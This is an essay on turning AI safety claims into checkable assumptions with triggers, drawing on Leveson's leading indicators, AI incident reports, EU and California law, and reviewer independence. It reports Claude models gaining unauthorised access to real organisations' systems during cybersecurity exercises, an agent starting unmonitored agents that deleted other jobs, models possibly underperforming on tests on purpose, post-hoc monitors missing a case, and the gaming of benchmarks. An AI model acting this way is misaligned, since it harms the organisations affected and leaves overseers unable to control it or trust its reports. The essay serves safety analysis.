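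In 1984 a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, released a toxic gas in one of the worst industrial accidents in history. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) describes how the plant had turned off the refrigeration that kept the chemical at a safe temperature, probably to save money. Staff then raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound, so it could no longer give an early warning. Two years before the accident, an audit had shown that the plant's safety assumptions were failing, because many of its safety devices were broken or inadequate. The owner, Union Carbide, did not make sure that anyone fixed them.

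### Leveson's leading indicators

Leveson criticises safety cases, but she thinks engineers should write down their assumptions. She defines a *leading indicator* as a warning sign that a safety assumption is broken or dangerously weak and that someone must act to prevent an accident. Her method borrows some terms from RAND's assumption-based planning and adds a system for monitoring the assumptions while the plant or product is in use.

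The steps below apply it to the invented developer whose model finds security flaws, and which assumes that nobody will steal the model.

1. *Record the assumption*, along with the danger that makes it matter. Here the danger is that a thief could use the model without any safeguards.
2. *Protect it.* Leveson calls such measures *shaping actions*. The developer might require two people to approve any access to the model's files.
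3. *Plan for its failure.* *Hedging actions* prepare for the possibility that the protection doesn't work. The developer can't get a stolen model back, so it decides in advance whom to warn, and reports the flaws the model has already found so that software companies can fix them.
4. *Watch for signs.* Some changes are predictable, and Leveson calls these *signposts*. Opening a new data centre, for example, could require a fresh security review. Regular checks can catch changes that nobody planned, such as a steady rise in the number of employees who can reach the model's files.
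5. *Name who responds.* One person counts those employees each month. Another, who doesn't work for the team building the model, has the authority to cut off access.

Every indicator should specify the assumption it concerns, how and when someone will check it, and what they will do if the assumption has failed. Collecting more data does not replace this plan. NASA was gathering 600 safety measurements a month for its space shuttle programme just before it lost Columbia, but according to Leveson none helped predict the loss.

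People tend to play down information that is stressful or conflicts with other goals, which psychologists call *defensive avoidance*. Leveson therefore wants organisations to write their action plans before they need them. For the same reason, she suggests that an independent group may need to do the monitoring, rather than managers who also have a schedule to meet.

She also advises against ignoring an assumption because it seems unlikely to fail. Boeing estimated that its 787 would have a certain kind of battery failure once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000. Leveson would consider monitoring any assumption that could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. An occasional check takes much less effort than a new safeguard, so a developer could reserve its safeguards for the key assumptions and still check the others from time to time.

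The evidence for the method is limited. Researchers tried a related technique at a drinking-water plant and identified 43 warning signs, 37 of which the staff had not been using. The plant adopted 14. This suggests that a systematic search finds signs that experienced operators miss, but it doesn't show that the search prevents accidents. Leveson recorded the assumptions behind an aircraft collision-avoidance system without unreasonable effort, but she acknowledges that her evidence is anecdotal.

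In 2015 Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed *dynamic safety cases*, which change while a system is in use. Engineers identify the main uncertainties in the safety argument, monitor them, analyse the results and change the system or the argument in response. Carmen Cârlan and colleagues adapted the idea to frontier AI in 2024, proposing to link claims in a safety case to measurements with set limits, so that software can alert the developer when a result undermines a claim. Such a system needs a rule for missing data. If a sensor stops working and the software keeps showing the last good result, the safety case will look sound even though the claim that depends on that sensor is no longer being checked.

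### The parts of a trigger

A *trigger* is an observation, named in advance, that counts as the failure of an assumption and requires a stated response. It has six parts. The invented example below is for a developer that assumes its monitoring misses at most 1% of dangerous requests.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | What someone will look at | How many of 300 staged dangerous requests the monitoring misses |
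| Threshold | Which result counts as failure | Eight or more misses, or no result |
| Frequency | How often someone will look | Every Monday, and after any change to the monitoring |
| Owner | Who has to act | The head of safeguards, or a named deputy, neither of whom reports to the product team |
| Response | What they have to do | Stop accepting new customers and repeat the test. If it fails again, limit the model to staff and withdraw the published risk estimate |
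| Deadline | How soon | One day for the repeat test, and one more day for the rest |

A lower threshold detects a rise in the miss rate sooner but causes more false alarms. If the monitoring misses 1 per cent of dangerous requests, a weekly test will show eight or more misses by chance about once every 20 months. If the rate rises to 3 per cent, a threshold of eight will detect the change within a week or two on average. A threshold of twelve would almost never cause a false alarm, but detecting the same change would take about five weeks on average. The developer in the example chose the lower threshold and limited its first response, so that it loses one day of new customers if the alarm is false.

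When a finding could invalidate a safety case, OpenAI's September rule on pausing training sets a response and a deadline. But each safety case still has to specify who will look for such findings.

### Filters that were off for eleven months

Anthropic uses *classifiers*, automatic filters that read requests and answers, to stop its more capable models from helping anyone make biological weapons. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that the classifiers worked in real time and that it manually vetted users before exempting them from the classifiers. The exemptions it listed covered up to 10,000 people at a life sciences company, government users with American security clearances, and a few hundred others. It rated the risk in this category "very low but not negligible".

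The list left out about 50,000 contractors who worked on platforms where people converse with Claude and judge its answers to help Anthropic improve its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on any of the roughly 133 million exchanges on these platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Outside companies had vetted the contractors, and many of those companies could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic now thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job as a contractor.

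The false assumption was that everyone who could use the models either went through the classifiers or had passed Anthropic's own vetting. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the classifiers and the record of what they flagged, so the absence of flags could have meant either that the contractors were behaving well or that nobody was checking.

The absence of flags could have been a clue. Some people on these platforms were trying to get harmful answers as part of Anthropic's safety testing. Working classifiers would almost certainly have flagged some of their attempts, so a platform that reported none for months probably had a fault. But someone would have had to expect flags and be responsible for asking why there weren't any.

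Anthropic had put more effort into testing whether people could defeat the classifiers. It offered up to $45,000 for a new jailbreak that worked on a wide range of dangerous requests, and more than 100 hackers took part each month. The contractors didn't need a jailbreak to get past the classifiers. Mowshowitz remarks that if someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had avoided them entirely rather than defeated them.

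The classifiers' own records could not have revealed the problem. The gap ended in April 2026. That same month, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to a separate failure on these platforms, where a few contractors had gained access to models outside their assigned work. To find out whether anyone had exploited the missing classifiers, Anthropic had to go back and search the conversations for harmful biological content. It used Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the safety-testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

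That result is reassuring only if Sonnet 5 would have flagged real misuse. Anthropic can estimate this from the safety tests by counting how many of the testers' harmful conversations the model flagged and how many it missed. The search was good if the 378 it flagged were nearly all of them, but poor if there were several thousand.

Anthropic also thinks misuse was unlikely because most of the conversations were short, and it expects an untrained person to need help over weeks or months to make a weapon. That expectation is another assumption, and in February the company had written that it was "not in a position to have a confident view" on whether a single session could give meaningful help.

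In its August report, Anthropic changed its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". It had found no sign of harm, but the discovery made it think it probably had similar problems it did not know about. This is a sound reason to revise the rating, because a safeguard that stays off unnoticed for eleven months is evidence about how well the company checks all its safeguards.

The revision came about four months after the gap ended, in the next scheduled report. If Anthropic had published a trigger with a seven-day deadline, it would have had to withdraw the February rating as soon as it learned of the gap. An invented trigger for this assumption might read:

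> Every hour, an automatic system will test every route through which anyone can use the model, including contractors' platforms, by sending a harmless request that the classifiers should block. If any route returns an answer, or the system gets no result, the head of safeguards will close that route within an hour. If the classifiers were off for more than a day, we will mark our published risk rating as under review within seven days.

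The test requests don't depend on the classifiers' records, so the setting that turned off both the classifiers and their records would have set off the trigger within an hour. But the system can test only the routes on its list. February's report did not include the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, and a list made by the same people might have left them out too. The developer should therefore build the list from its computers' records of where requests come from.

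Missing records also caused trouble inside Anthropic. ai.rud.is describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources, and the agent started others that were also unmonitored. People found out when one of these agents deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

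### Test environments that were not isolated

In the second case, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic runs these exercises without the safeguards it puts on its released models, to measure everything a model can do. It wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that this "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained." That condition failed when a misconfiguration connected the models to the internet.

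Anthropic attributed the mistake to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the test environments. Leveson warns that when two groups control the same process, each may assume the other is taking care of safety. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have tested the environments' connections beforehand and watched the logs during the exercises, and that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitoring examined only 0.2 per cent of the category of traffic in which the incidents occurred.

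This assumption would have been easy to check. Before each exercise, a program could try to reach an outside website from the model's machine and block the exercise if it connected. The check would have to run every time, because a later settings change could reconnect a machine that had passed.

Anthropic acted quickly once it had a reason to look. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment. On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing its own records and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. It found three incidents the next day and published them on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

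The review also depended on the assumption that Anthropic had found all the relevant runs. Anthropic reported that it had examined 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, a figure readers could easily mistake for the total number of such runs. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed the set that contained the fourth incident, from January. The isolation had therefore failed about three months earlier than the July account suggested.

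Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of an internet connection, without first deciding which exercises might have had access. This was more than 3,000 times as many transcripts as before, and it included training runs and tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic still assumed that the set contained every relevant transcript, but it relied much less on anyone's judgement about where a problem could occur.

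A developer can check the coverage of such a search by comparing it with a list that someone else made for another purpose. Irregular, for example, presumably has its own records of the exercises it ran. If those records listed 5,000 runs and the search covered 4,600, the developer would know before announcing a result that 400 were missing.

Anthropic also had to withdraw part of its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had mostly written that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. In one experiment, researchers edited the record of the most serious incident to make it clearer that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic acknowledged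 that it had relied too heavily on the models' own account of their beliefs.

The developer's response depends on why the assumption failed. If the only problem was a bad configuration, the developer can fix it by securing its test machines. If the model is also reckless, the developer has to change how it trains and monitors the model, even where its machines are secure. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the incidents, the ones that review a model's written reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Its live blocking monitors caught such behaviour reliably. A trigger should therefore depend on what the model did, such as connecting to an outside system, and not only on the model's account of it.

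METR is now investigating the four incidents under an agreement that gives it access to transcripts from other periods and to employees, who may share confidential information. This access lets METR test the coverage of Anthropic's searches, which it could not do from a published report.

### What the law asks for

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have legal duties under the European Union's AI Act, and can sign its *Code of Practice* to show that they meet them. Signatories agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and describes the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined.

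This comes close to requiring triggers, but the developer chooses the conditions. It could write that its justification would fail "if our safeguards prove less effective than expected", and nobody could tell when that had happened. It could also choose a condition that the AI Office could check against the developer's records, such as the classifiers having stopped running on any route to the model for more than an hour.

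California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework remains legally unclear. The law doesn't require developers to list the conditions under which their safety claims would fail.

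SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. In the case of Anthropic's February report, an investigator with access to the company's settings could establish that the classifiers were off for 50,000 contractors. It would be harder to decide whether Anthropic had acted reasonably in rating the risk without checking the contractors' platforms. A developer that tested every route each hour could use the results to show why it had believed its claim.

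SB 53 requires developers to report some incidents to the state, but its definition of an incident mostly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers in ways that greatly increase the risk of such harm. Neither the missing classifiers nor the misconfigured exercises clearly qualify. A developer could therefore discover that a key assumption had been false for months without having to report it, unless its own framework required it to.

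An enforcer can easily verify that a developer published its documents on time and updated them after a publicly known incident. With access to internal records, it can also determine whether a precisely worded condition occurred and whether the named person responded before the deadline. It cannot verify that a risk was "very low" if the developer never defined the term. It also cannot reconstruct events that nobody recorded, so a developer that keeps poor logs is harder to hold to account. A regulator could remove that advantage by treating missing records as a failure.

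Outsiders without legal powers can verify much less. In August 2026, US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic for the logs of the July incidents. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released them and had not fully answered most of his questions. One question was how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised container. If Anthropic could count these cases, the number would have helped outsiders judge whether the isolation assumption had failed elsewhere.

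It also matters which document contains a promise. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy "our voluntary safety policy" and has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. If the company breaks a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, California may be unable to penalise it for violating its framework. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February, Mowshowitz asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* whether it had softened its commitments to avoid violating SB 53. The company gave other reasons for the change. But any developer has an incentive to soften its commitments under a law that penalises broken promises and lets developers decide what to promise. The EU's approach reduces this incentive, because a signatory has to name some conditions under which its justification would fail, and the AI Office can ask for better ones if they are too vague to check.

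## A heavily qualified claim rewritten, and objections to the method

An invented developer wants to release a model to the public through its own service. It writes this passage for the system card:

> Extensive testing suggests that our model gives no meaningful help with a serious cyberattack. This claim has the following limitations:
>
> 1. Our tests may not have brought out everything the model can do.
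> 2. Better prompting, new tools or further training might improve its results.
> 3. The model may have recognised some of the tests.
> 4. Our practice network is simpler than a real company's.
> 5. Nobody was defending the practice network during the tests.
> 6. We switched off our misuse filters for the tests, so the results do not reflect ordinary use.
> 7. Our filters may not block every harmful request.
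> 8. Determined users may find ways around our filters.
> 9. Results varied slightly from run to run.
> 10. We gave the model instructions only in English.
> 11. Attackers' methods and resources may change.
> 12. No test can rule out every risk.

All twelve caveats are true. But if a criminal used the model to shut down a hospital group's computers, the developer could cite most of them in its defence.

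### Completing the claim

The developer first has to define "meaningful" and "serious", and add a probability, a period and a decision:

> There is less than a 2 per cent chance that, from 11 January to 10 July 2027, anyone will use version 1 of our model to carry out a cyberattack that causes more than $500 million in losses and that they could not have carried out without the model. This holds with or without our misuse filters. We are relying on this claim to decide whether to release the model through our own service.

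The developer's board chose the 2 per cent limit. The developer also has to disclose its evidence, which the original passage left out. Its main test is an attack on a replica of a company's network. With the filters off, the model completed the attack in 6 of 200 attempts, or 3 per cent. The developer thinks a model would have to succeed more than 15 per cent of the time to give meaningful help.

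### From twelve caveats to four assumptions

Caveats 1, 2 and 12 all mean that someone might get the model to do more than it did in the tests, so one assumption can replace all three.

Other caveats could never change the decision. The claim covers the model without its filters, so it would still hold if the filters failed, and the developer can therefore delete caveats 7 and 8. Switching off the filters made the tests stricter, though caveat 6 makes it sound like a weakness. OpenAI gave a similar caveat about incidents in outside cybersecurity tests, which took place in "reduced-safeguard configurations that did not reflect ordinary deployment". That was useful to customers who wanted to know whether the released model would behave the same way. But a tester who wants to know the most a model can do should switch off the filters, as the UK's AI Security Institute had done in one of those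 tests.

The lack of defenders (caveat 5) also made the practice attack easier than a real one, so correcting for it could only lower the estimated risk. The variation between runs (caveat 9) is too small to matter, because a model that succeeds in 6 of 200 attempts probably has a true success rate between about 1 and 6.5 per cent, well below 15 per cent.

Caveat 10 could matter because the claim covers users who write in any language. The developer spends a day running 200 more attempts in four other languages. The model succeeds in five of these attempts, and the developer deletes the caveat.

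Caveat 11 is too vague to check, so the developer asks which change in attackers' methods would make the claim false. Attackers might, for example, learn to do more with a weak model, so that a success rate of 10 per cent would be enough to help them. The claim therefore depends on the 15 per cent threshold, which did not appear in any of the twelve caveats.

This leaves four assumptions, including the ones behind caveats 3 and 4. The developer estimates that if any one of them were false, the risk would rise to between 3 and 6 per cent. That is over the limit, so all four are key assumptions.

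### The rewritten record

The developer rewords each assumption so that someone can check it, and adds a trigger. The head of safeguards, who does not report to the product team, is responsible for all the responses in the last column.

| Assumption | Evidence | What would contradict it | Who can check it | Next check | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody with eight weeks and $200,000 can get the model above 15 per cent on the practice attack | An outside team with that budget succeeded in 14 of 200 attempts | Any team within the budget succeeds in more than 30 of 200 attempts | The outside team, and researchers who borrow the practice network | 12 April 2027, and after any update to the model | Within two days, limit the model to vetted security companies |
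| The model also stays at or below 15 per cent on real companies' networks | On copies of networks from a bank, a hospital group and a power company, it succeeded in 4, 9 and 11 of 200 attempts | More than 30 successes in 200 attempts on any copy | The outside team, with the networks' owners | 8 March 2027, on two more networks that the outside team chooses | The same, and warn companies with similar networks |
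| A model at or below 15 per cent gives no meaningful help | With a stronger model that scores 18 per cent, 5 of 40 amateur teams completed the practice attack. Without it, 4 of 40 did | In a trial with 100 teams on each side, those with the stronger model succeed at least 10 percentage points more often | The university group that runs the trial | 10 May 2027 | The same limit within two days, and withdraw the claim |
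| The model tried as hard in the tests as it would for an attacker | Weak. Training a copy on similar attacks raised its success rate only from 3 to 5 per cent | Signs that the model failed any test on purpose | Nobody can check it reliably | 5 July 2027, or sooner if someone develops a reliable test | Take the model offline within a day |

### The assumption that nobody can check

A written plan to fail a test would contradict the last assumption, but the absence of one is only weak evidence for it. The developer also can't count on better tests soon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

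It is better for the developer to keep the untestable assumption and include the doubt about it in the risk estimate, because the claim would depend on the assumption even if the developer deleted it.

The developer puts the risk at 0.1 per cent if every assumption holds. It gives the first two assumptions a 5 per cent chance each of failing, and the third a 10 per cent chance, because a trial with 40 teams on each side could easily miss a modest effect. The risk would be 5 per cent if the first failed, 4 per cent if the second did and 3 per cent if the third did, so together they add about 0.7 percentage points. The developer adds another 0.2 points for minor assumptions and for the chance that several assumptions fail together. The total is about 1 per cent, which the developer would have published if it had ignored the last assumption.

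It then estimates a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the model held back, in which case the risk would be 6 per cent. This adds between 0.3 and 0.9 points. The published statement reads:

> We estimate the risk at between 1.3 and 1.9 per cent, against a limit of 2 per cent. Up to 0.9 points of this come from the possibility that the model did not try its hardest in our tests, which we cannot check. We put the chance of that at 5 to 15 per cent. Anyone who puts it above 16 per cent should conclude that the risk is over our limit.

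The developer's highest guess, 15 per cent, is suspiciously close to the 16 per cent that would have prevented the release. A board member who sees both numbers can ask where the 15 came from. The original caveat, "The model may have recognised some of the tests", would not have prompted that question.

If the board isn't satisfied with the answer, the developer could also rely on its filters. But the two caveats it deleted about filters would then become key assumptions, and the developer would need evidence that the filters work.

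### Secrets and gaming

Developers may object that this much detail would help competitors, which is the reason Anthropic gave for redacting parts of METR's assessment of its research. A full account of how the outside team got the model to succeed in 14 attempts could also be a guide for criminals.

However, the developer can publish an assumption, its threshold and the result without publishing the method. The table doesn't reveal which flaws the model exploited or whose networks the developer copied. Reviewers can see the withheld material and tell readers how much it matters. METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving developers only a narrow right to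 redact sensitive information and letting reviewers keep editorial control, so that a developer can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

But if reviewers keep their evidence secret and publish only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can judge the reviewers.

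A published threshold also gives developers a target to optimize for. *How to game the METR plot* raises this problem with METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long the tasks take humans. In 2025 the leading models scored between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks, all with public topics. A developer could raise its model's score by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to. One extra success among the 14 tasks would raise the success rate in that range by about 7 percentage points.

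A developer making a safety claim would usually want a low score. It could get one by training its model to refuse anything that resembles the practice attack, even if the model stayed just as useful to a criminal who worded the request differently. The requirement in the second row of the table makes this harder. The outside team chooses new networks for each check, so the developer knows the 15 per cent threshold but not what the next test will contain.

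Keeping the threshold vague would not solve the problem, because the developer could then reinterpret a bad result without having to manipulate the test.

### Small risks, candour and numbers

Four rows are easier to read than twelve caveats, but a short list can hide many small risks that add up. In the example, the allowance of 0.2 points covers both these risks and joint failures. If the correct allowance were 0.3, the developer's highest estimate would be just over 2 per cent. Reviewers should therefore examine the allowance as closely as the four main assumptions.

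Another objection is that the method penalizes honest developers. When Anthropic disclosed that its filters had been off for tens of thousands of contractors, it got a headline about bioweapons. A developer that had never looked for such a gap would have had nothing to disclose. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may fear the reputational and legal consequences of giving reviewers access. They suggest agreeing in advance how to publish findings and how to handle demands for disclosure from courts or governments.

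Developers can also ask for time to fix a problem before it becomes public. Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) that this is among the principles OpenAI wants its assessors to follow. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, provided it has a fixed limit.

Even with these measures, developers still benefit from saying nothing. The best remedy is to require every developer to fill in the same table, so that an empty cell is as conspicuous as a bad result. Customers can require this in their contracts, and governments can require it by law. According to Charnock and colleagues, an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. These audits would be more informative if the law also specified what a safety claim must contain.

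The objection about false precision is partly correct. Distinguishing a 15 per cent chance from a 16 per cent chance would take more experience of models that hide their abilities than anyone has. Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in a cybersecurity safety case. They found it difficult to produce credible numbers and rounded their estimates to avoid suggesting too much confidence. But they found that producing estimates can improve the safety case.

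The numbers in the example are useful mainly because they show where people disagree. Two board members may both call the risk "low" without realising that one thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the model held back and the other thinks 30 per cent. By the developer's arithmetic, the second should vote against the release. Numbers also let a developer that can't defend a limit of 2 per cent make a weaker claim, such as less than 5 per cent, with more confidence. The board would then have to decide whether that is acceptable.

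### How independent are the reviewers?

Three of the four rows in the table depend on checks by people outside the developer, so their reliability is limited by those people's access and independence.

Reviewers began working inside AI companies only recently. Charnock and colleagues describe what they consider the first such assessment, in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents and found several unknown vulnerabilities. Finding that many in three weeks suggests that a larger team would have found more. In the second assessment, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

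OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors in November allow longer visits, but with many restrictions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for one of them, a non-profit research group that will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour:

| Subject | What Transluce can do | What OpenAI controls |
|---|---|---|
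| Access | Use several models, including at least one internal one, and read their raw reasoning | Whether to grant requests for more |
| Staff | Propose who will work at OpenAI | Whether to approve them |
| Money | Accept no payment | It pays for computing power and provides equipment and workspace |
| Publication | Decide what its report concludes, and reveal whether redactions meaningfully affected the conclusions | It can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |
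| Disputes | Appeal to OpenAI's executives and to a board committee | It handles disputes first |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will give the board committee an unredacted report, and will publish what it asked to see and whether OpenAI agreed. Readers can then tell whether Transluce looked and found nothing or was not allowed to look.

Another assessor, Apollo Research, has six people working within OpenAI for four months, according to its report *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, according to terms that Mowshowitz quotes.

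NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports further limits. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. She argued that employees help reviewers find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

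Access doesn't guarantee independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a RAND programme, to a charity whose main funders are investors in Anthropic, but admits being unable to prove that anyone intended the money for METR. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its regulator, Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

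METR's published reviews of Anthropic's February and August risk reports included criticisms of the company. But those criticisms don't show what METR might have missed or been too friendly to pursue. A reviewer with close ties to a developer has little reason to invent faults, so readers can give its criticisms more weight than its approval.

The developer in the example should therefore publish who pays each reviewer, what ties they have to the company, what they asked to see but could not, and who can end their work. It could also assign different assumptions to reviewers with different funders. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods, so some of this information should already exist.

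### Claims that the method cannot rescue

The method works best for claims about things people can measure, such as whether a filter is running, whether a test machine can reach the internet, or how often a model completes a task. It works poorly for claims about what a model intends, about dangers nobody has thought of, and about models much more capable than any that exist. It is also less useful for models that anyone can download, because no one can recall them once a trigger is met.

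The most serious risks often involve these claims. Cotra argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. She also thinks companies' claims about this risk are far too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. In her view, reviewers should spend less time checking claims and more time producing evidence, by forming hypotheses about the risks and finding creative ways to test them.

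She is right that a better table can't replace missing science. If a developer applied the method to the claim "our next model will not try to escape human control", it might write "nobody can check it reliably" in every row. That result would still be useful, because it would identify the questions researchers need to answer and prevent the developer from presenting its hopes as findings.

A claim that fails the method may still be true, and the model may be safe, but the decision-maker should act as if the developer had made no claim. A power company that receives the original passage with its twelve caveats should first ask the developer to complete the claim and provide the table. If the developer can't or won't, the company should ask what it would let the model do with no assurance of safety. It might let the model look for flaws in a copy of the company's network, on machines with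 no connection to the live controls, and reconsider in three months. A decision-maker should normally refuse any step that nobody can reverse, such as giving the model control of the grid or publishing it for anyone to download.

Refusing to use a model can also be dangerous. If criminals are already using a similar model to attack power stations, the company may need this one to find its own weaknesses first. It can reasonably accept a risk it can't estimate, but it should record this need as its reason and name the person who accepted the risk, instead of citing the developer's claim.
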